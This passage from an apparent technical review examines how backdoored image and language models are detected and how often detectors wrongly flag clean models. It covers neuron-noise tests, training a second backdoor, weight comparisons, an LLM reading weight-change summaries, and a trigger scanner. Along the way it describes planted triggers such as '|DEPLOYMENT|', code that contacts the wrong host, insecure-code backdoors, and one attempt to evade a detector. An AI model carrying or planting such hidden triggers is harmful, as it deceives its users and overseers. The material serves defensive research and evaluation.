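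Since the method suppresses the target class's own features, an attacker could try to evade it by using those features as the trigger. Yang and colleagues tested this with pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. The improved MMBD still caught the backdoor in at least 90% of runs. At the strongest setting, the features of images stamped with the trigger were almost as similar to those of dogs (0.64 on average) as other dogs' features were (0.67). The penalty should therefore have hidden much of the trigger, and it isn't clear why it didn't.

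### Adversarial noise in the neurons

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, do the opposite of clean fine-tuning and look for small changes to the weights that cause as many errors as possible on clean images. (This is the same Xu who led the work on *Universal Soldier*.) They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias, the constant added to its input, by 1 + ξ. Then they solve

maximise the loss on clean images over δ and ξ, with neither larger than ε

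For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.3, so no change exceeds 30%. These changes all work together to raise the loss, unlike Jin and colleagues' random noise.

In a backdoored model, some neurons provide a shortcut to the target class. Changes that raise the loss tend to activate the shortcut, so the model's wrong predictions are concentrated in that class. A clean model has no such shortcut and should make fewer errors, spread over many classes.

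The results varied between runs, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They use a mask to pick out a small set of features, just before the final layer, that is enough to classify clean images, then give the noisy model only the remaining features. This hardly affected the accuracy of clean models, but it made backdoored models assign many more images to the target class. The test flags a model if its predictions are concentrated in one class.

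On CIFAR-10, the method flagged none of 60 clean models, 20 for each of three architectures, and 290 of 300 backdoored ones. It also flagged none of the ten clean models tested on each of Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For German traffic signs, Xu and colleagues report results only for backdoored models.

These clean models may have been easy to recognise, because Neural Cleanse also flagged none of the 60 on CIFAR-10, whereas in Yang and colleagues' experiments it wrongly flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 28% of runs. The noise experiments also don't separately test clean models with strong natural triggers, which would be the hardest case. If the noise activated such a trigger, a clean model's errors might also collect in one class.

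The two groups also disagree about BTI-DBF, a search that separates a model's ordinary features from possible backdoor features. Xu and colleagues found that it flagged none of their 20 clean ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. According to Yang and colleagues, it flags every clean model because it always names some class as the target. They added a threshold so that a model could pass, but the stricter of their two versions still flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 60% of runs. The false-positive rate can therefore depend as much on the rule for turning a search result into a verdict as on the search itself.

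Xu and colleagues also tried removing backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning, with 5% of the clean data and a learning rate of 0.005. The ASR fell below 5% for three attacks on CIFAR-10, but only from 99.4% to 87.8% for BadNets and from 100% to 99.99% for Blended. A test that requires a fall of 20 points would miss both planted triggers. The neuron-noise test detected all 20 BadNets models and 18 of the 20 Blended models of the same architecture, so it may work on some backdoors that clean fine-tuning leaves intact.

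### Adding another backdoor

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose a test for language models that starts to train a new backdoor into the suspect. They expect a model that already has a backdoor to learn another one more easily. The defender makes a set of examples that pair invented triggers with unwanted outputs and begins training both the suspect and a clean baseline model on them. The suspect counts as backdoored if

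initial loss of the clean model − initial loss of the suspect > τ

where τ is a threshold. The initial loss matters because the two models soon become equally good at the new task. Strictly speaking, the first loss is measured before training has changed any weights. At that point the test asks how readily the suspect already gives unwanted outputs in response to unfamiliar triggers.

Rachapudi and colleagues split the examples in two. They used one half to plant nine backdoors in Llama-3.2-1B and the other half to train a new trigger into both this model and a clean one. The backdoored model had a clearly lower loss at the start of training on the new trigger. The gap was about the same when the model had fewer backdoors, including just one.

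This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that poisoning can make a language model easier to manipulate in general. But the suspect model had already trained on half the examples, so it may just have learned their style and the kind of answer expected. A fairer comparison would use a suspect model whose backdoor came from different data and a clean model trained on harmless examples in the same style.

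The results are loss curves, without a value for τ or a false-positive rate. Finding out how much initial losses vary between clean models would require testing many of them. Watermarked models could also cause false positives. Some owners train a model to respond to a secret phrase to prove it is theirs, and Rachapudi and colleagues point out that this works the same way as a backdoor.

Khilar's weight comparison can detect a backdoor as well as identify its trigger, but it can also flag clean models trained with different settings. The detection threshold is the highest score that any token reached in a set of clean models. All the backdoored models exceeded it. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate also exceeded it, by 5% and 6%. The original false-positive rate was measured only on models trained with one set of settings. Khilar recommends normalising the score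 to correct for differences in settings.

### The tests compared

The tests need different kinds of access and can fail on different clean models:

| Test | What it changes | Expected in a backdoored model | Expected in a clean model | Access needed | Known source of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | weights, through training on clean data | candidate's ASR falls by more than 20 points | ASR falls by 20 points or less | weights, clean training data, a candidate trigger | natural triggers that only just work, or that the clean data don't support |
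| Symmetric feature differencing | activations, by swapping features between images | candidate uses features that don't separate the two classes | candidate uses the features that separate them | activations, a few clean images, a candidate trigger | classes that are almost identical |
| Class subspace orthogonalization | the search, by penalising a class's own features | one class still has an extreme result | no class stands out | weights, about ten clean images per class | too few clean images |
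| Adversarial neuron noise | weights and biases, to cause errors on clean images | errors collect in one class | errors are fewer and more spread out | weights, clean images equal to 1% of the training set | none found in 80 clean models |
| Adding a new backdoor | weights, though the deciding loss comes before they change | low initial loss | higher initial loss | weights, invented backdoor examples, a clean baseline model | not measured |
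| Comparison with the original model | nothing | weight changes act unusually strongly on some token | no token stands out | weights of the suspect and its trusted original | an unfamiliar learning rate |

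## What the reported false-positive rates support

A false-positive rate of zero can come from a good detector or from a small test. *Lie Detector* reports a false-positive rate of zero in ten of its sixteen main settings, but each setting had only 10 or 20 clean models. A detector that wrongly flags one clean model in ten has a 12% chance of flagging none of 20 clean models.

### No false positives in a small sample

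Let p be the detector's true FPR, and suppose the n clean models in a test are independent draws from the kind of models the detector will face later. The chance of no false positives is then (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the FPR. If the true FPR were higher, a test of n clean models would have less than a 5% chance of producing no false positives.

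| Clean models, none flagged | Upper bound on the FPR |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 13 | 20.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A reported FPR of 0% in one of *Lie Detector*'s settings is therefore compatible with a true FPR of up to 13.9% for ResNet-18 and 25.9% for CLIP and LLaVA. The 5% reported in some settings is one false positive among 20 models, which is compatible with a true FPR of up to 21.6%. Tests of this size can still reveal large differences. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 6 of 20 clean models in a setting where *Lie Detector* flagged none. Two detectors with the same FPR would differ that much only about 2% of the time.

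The ablation gives a tighter bound. If each of its six settings had ten clean models, the full method flagged none of 60, so the average FPR over the six architectures is probably below 4.9%. The FPR for any single architecture could be much higher. Only 12 of these models would have been flagged without the fine-tuning step, and clearing all 12 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22.1% in such cases. The evidence that natural triggers survive fine-tuning comes from these 12 models at most.

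### When few models are backdoored

Suppose a public repository holds 100,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored. A detector that catches every backdoor and has a false-positive rate of 5% will flag those 100 models and 4,995 clean ones, so only about 2% of the flagged models are backdoored. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| FPR | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are backdoored |
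|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9% | 100 | 13,886 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

An experiment with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models hides this problem. With an FPR of 5%, about 95% of the models flagged in such an experiment would be backdoored.

A positive result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by the true-positive rate divided by the FPR. For the detector above, this factor is 1/0.05, or 20. A buyer who has reason to think one supplier in ten is dishonest starts with odds of 1 to 9 and ends with 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. If the true FPR is 13.9%, which a test on 20 clean models with no false positives can't rule out, the factor is about 7 and the probability 44%. That may justify asking the supplier for the training data, but not making an accusation. Confirming that the candidate trigger works on new images wouldn't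 change this, because a natural trigger would work too.

### Many chances to be wrong

A detector that examines each possible target class separately, like Neural Cleanse, has many chances to flag a clean model, even if the chance of a false positive is only 0.1% per class. For a model with 200 classes, and treating the classes as independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

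If a detector tests each class separately and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each clean class, it will flag about 18% of clean models with 200 classes, assuming the errors are independent. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it will flag about 63%. To keep the rate per model at 5% with 200 classes, the rate per class would have to be about 0.026%. Classes in a real model aren't independent, and if their errors tend to occur together, the rate per model with 200 classes is lower than 18%. It can't be more than 20%, the sum of the 200 separate chances.

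The same arithmetic applies to an institution that repeats the fine-tuning test with several learning rates or candidate triggers and flags the model if the ASR falls by more than 20 points in any run. Five independent runs, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would flag 23% of clean models.

A simple remedy is to treat the whole procedure as one test and run all of it on clean models, as Khilar's weight comparison does. It scores about 49,000 tokens at up to ten places in the network, roughly half a million scores per model, and keeps only the highest. Clean models go through the same procedure, so their highest scores already include the effect of searching so widely.

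### A different learning rate

The bounds above also assume that the clean models in the test resemble the ones a buyer will receive. Khilar's false positives show how easily this assumption can fail: two of the six clean models were flagged, both trained at an unusually low learning rate.

The score depends on the difference between the suspect model's weight changes and those of a clean reference model. Khilar notes that if a layer of the suspect model hasn't changed, this difference contains only the reference model's changes and can look abnormal. Something similar presumably happens when a low learning rate leaves all the changes small. Rescaling every model's changes to a typical size before the comparison reduced false positives from 2 of 6 to 0 of 6, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that run.

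The explanation makes the improvement believable, but six models are too few to show that the problem is gone, since the upper bound on the false-positive rate is still 39.3%. An honest supplier's training could also differ in other ways, such as the number of epochs or the mix of data, and rescaling might not correct for those.

### Seven false positives in 320 clean models

Much larger tests are possible. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open language model, to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase makes the code contact the wrong host, such as one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and makes a one-page list of the tokens that the changes affect most. The language model GPT-6 Astra reads this page and a brief describing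 what the fine-tuning was meant to change. It estimates the probability that the fine-tuned model does something else that matters for security, and an estimate above 50% counts as a flag.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Each clean model had its own random seed and training data. The false-positive rate is 2.2%, with an upper bound of 4.07%. Before building the test models, Bulut had set a limit of 9 false positives, the most that would keep the upper bound below 5%.

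An earlier pilot by Bulut produced no false positives in 21 clean models. This is weaker evidence than the 2.2% result, because the upper bound on the pilot's false-positive rate is 13.3%. The pilot also caught only 2 of 17 backdoored models, and a detector that rarely flags anything will have a low FPR regardless of how well it detects backdoors. The newer method has the same problem on LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and add small matrices to them. It flagged none of the 48 clean adapters and none of the 48 backdoored ones.

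Refusing to answer can have the same effect. Bulut describes an audit by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra examined 103 unedited public models. It flagged only one, but gave no verdict on the other 102.

Bulut also tried to make the clean models harder to tell from backdoored ones. Two more groups of 320 clean models learned from answers that contained ".invalid" addresses as often as a backdoored model's training answers do, but only where the task asked for such an address. A method that just reacts to words from the training data should flag these models. GPT-6 Astra flagged 2 in one group and 3 in the other.

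Bulut points out a weakness in these controls. GPT-6 Astra almost never saw the word that was supposed to mislead it, because only 2 of all 736 models of this kind, including some outside the two main groups, had "invalid" anywhere on their page. The original model already wrote ".invalid" addresses when a task asked for them, so fine-tuning probably had little to change. The low rates show that the script usually leaves such words off the page, but not that a reader could tell them from signs of a backdoor.

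The brief helps avoid false positives on behaviour that somebody planted deliberately but without malice, such as the response to "Respond Spanish:". When Bulut changed the brief to allow the redirect to ".invalid", GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 models with that redirect. It also flagged none of 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when a certain phrase appears. Sixteen models are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are a harder test than ordinary clean models. *Lie Detector* has no equivalent of the brief, and an owner's watermark that fades during fine-tuning would look just like an attack.

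The false positives mostly depended on the model rather than on chance in a single review. Five of the seven clean models were flagged again under a different brief, and when Bulut had 31 pages reviewed twice, each page got the same verdict both times. Testing one clean model repeatedly is therefore no substitute for testing more clean models.

All of these models used the same training settings as the clean reference models in the script. Bulut did not test references with other settings, so the 4.07% bound doesn't cover the situation that caused Khilar's false positives.

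### A scanner with no false positives

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, report a scanner that caught 36 of 41 backdoored language models without any false positives. The backdoors were modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Many of them repeat training examples, including the trigger.
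2. Find phrases that occur often in these outputs.
3. Rank the phrases by three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the phrase while reading the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. Put each of the ten best candidates in front of 24 unrelated questions, and measure how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. Flag the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5.

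There were only 13 clean models, so the upper bound on the FPR is 20.6%. One of them, Llama-2-13b-chat, was nearly a false positive because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar and scored just below the threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for large public repositories, where even an FPR of 1% would mean that most flagged models are clean.

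The detection rate of 36 out of 41 is also less general than it looks. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and 39 of them were made from five base models by varying the seed and fine-tuning method.

A clean model trained to give a standard reply would be a harder test. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model to answer every message that mentions a recalled product with the same safety notice. The model may well memorise the product's name, and putting that name in front of 24 unrelated questions could produce 24 identical answers. The scanner would then flag a model that works as intended.

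For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner instead flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws. This rule caught five of the six models with such backdoors. In one of them, the candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret it as a distorted trigger, but it could also be a natural one that already worked before the poisoning. Trying the fragment on the original model would help settle this. Bullwinkel and colleagues give clean-model results only for the rule about similar answers, so the code rule's FPR is unknown.

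### Clean models that mislead several detectors

The TrojAI competition provides a larger sample of clean models and detectors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) examined the best detector from each team in the first 12 rounds and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. The total was 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%, and the share in a single round ranged from 1% to 14%.

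This much agreement would be surprising if the teams' errors were independent, unless the individual detectors had high FPRs. Six independent detectors with an FPR of 10% each, for example, would produce three or more false positives on only 1.6% of clean models. Some clean models are probably difficult for many detectors at once, so a buyer who confirms one detector's result with another can't simply multiply the two FPRs.

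Reese and colleagues found that the difficult models in rounds 4 and 5 tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. In EX-RAY's results, however, the scanner ABS had fewer false positives after the organisers introduced adversarial training, so the effect may depend on the detector. In round 5, half of the difficult models shared one of 11 training datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Reese and colleagues could not tell whether this dataset creates natural triggers or the detectors generalised poorly to it. In either case, a test without the grocery reviews would probably have produced lower FPRs.

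In round 11, at least half of the detectors misjudged only 1 of 108 clean models. Reese and colleagues also searched that round's models for small patches that forced a wrong class. After they excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, the rest worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones. So the detectors weren't responding only to the existence of an effective patch.

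False positives remained a problem throughout the programme. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well on new architectures but, much like Khilar's method, were extremely sensitive to changes in learning rate and number of epochs. Methods that analyse weights worked best on small models when the defender had a set of reference models. It became difficult to produce enough varied, high-quality reference models for large language models, so tests of detectors for the largest models are likely to include the fewest clean models.

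### Setting the threshold from clean models

Instead of choosing a threshold and then measuring the FPR, a defender can choose the FPR and let clean models determine the threshold. They run the detector on n clean models, rank the scores, and flag a new model if its score exceeds the k-th highest. If the new model is clean and comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. Ignoring ties,

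probability of a false positive = k / (n + 1)

In the fine-tuning test, the score is the fall in ASR. Suppose an institution runs the test on 99 clean models and the five largest falls are 31, 26, 22, 19 and 17 points. A threshold of 17 points gives an FPR of 5/100, or 5%, and a threshold of 31 points gives 1%. *Lie Detector*'s threshold of 20 points would have flagged three of the 99. With n clean models, the lowest FPR the institution can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so it needs at least 19 models to guarantee 5% and at least 999 to guarantee 0.1%.

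Khilar's threshold, the highest score among a set of clean models, corresponds to k = 1. For one of the three architectures, the set contained only one model, so the next clean model would be as likely as not to exceed the threshold. The absence of false positives on this architecture is therefore very little evidence of a low false-positive rate.

The formula gives the FPR averaged over all the sets of clean models the defender might have drawn, so the FPR from a particular set can be higher. With 19 clean models and the highest score as the threshold, the average FPR is 5%, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that the actual FPR is above 14.6%.

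Repeated measurements of the same models don't count towards n. Bulut mentions an auditing agent by Egler, Schulman and Carlini whose threshold gave 1% false positives in its audits of five harmless fine-tuned models. Many audits of five models can show how often the agent errs on those five, but they can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1/6, or 17%, on a sixth. Thresholds are easier to set precisely for detectors that check inputs, because 10,000 clean photographs are easy to collect. But the resulting false-positive rate is per input, not per model.

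The guarantee fails if the new model comes from a different population. One of Bulut's comparison methods was a short script that looks for new words in web addresses. Its threshold was the lowest value that flagged none of the clean models used during development. At that threshold, the script flagged 26 of 320 clean test models, which had been trained on different kinds of task from the development models. It also flagged 17 of 27 clean 1-billion-parameter Gemma models. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of those 27, but the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 10.5%.

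This is a serious obstacle for *Lie Detector*'s intended user, which hires outside companies because it can't train models itself. It would have to borrow a threshold from someone else's clean models, which will differ from its own in task, architecture and training. The search also uses both companies' models, so a clean model's score may depend on the model it is paired with. Calibration would need both pairs of clean models and pairs with one backdoored model, because an honest company could be falsely accused in either case.

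### A sound trial of the fine-tuning test

Showing that an FPR is below 5% takes at least 59 clean models with no false positives, or 320 with at most nine. Trials of this size are practical for small models. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 versions of Gemma 3 270M in 38.5 hours on one workstation. Researchers testing larger models may have to accept a weaker bound, which they should report next to the FPR.

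The clean models should vary in the things a buyer can't control, such as the supplier's learning rate, number of epochs, data and use of adversarial training. The trial should report the FPR for each group separately, since an average can hide a group in which the test usually fails. Models that share a seed or a dataset aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes the upper bound too low. Bulut therefore calculated the bounds only from models with separate seeds and data.

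Some of the clean models in the trial should be hard to distinguish from backdoored ones. One group could have strong natural triggers. Another could be trained on images that carry the attacker's patch but keep their correct labels, with the patch spread evenly over the classes so that it doesn't predict any of them. A third could contain an accidental shortcut that is missing from the buyer's data, like the dealer's watermark on the photographs of trucks. The test will probably fail on this third group, and the trial would show how often.

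The experimenters also have to check that the controls are as hard as intended, because Bulut's same-word models turned out to be easier. In the fine-tuning test, a clean model passes automatically if its candidate starts with an ASR of 20% or less. If 250 of 300 clean models pass for this reason, only the other 50 provide evidence on whether natural triggers survive fine-tuning. The FPR over all 300 still matters to a buyer, but the experimenters should also report the rate among the 50. They should count separately the cases where the search finds no usable candidate.

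The candidate's ASR before and after fine-tuning, which *Lie Detector* leaves out, should be published for every model in the trial. Readers could then calculate the error rates for any other threshold and see whether the result depends on the backdoors being strong. In one late TrojAI round, four detectors separated clean and backdoored language models perfectly when every trigger had an ASR above 95%. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing.

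Experimenters should fix the learning rate, the number of epochs and the threshold before anyone trains the test models. They can choose these values on a separate development set, trying as many combinations as they like. If they try ten learning rates on the test models and report the best one, a low FPR may only mean that one of the ten happened to suit those models.
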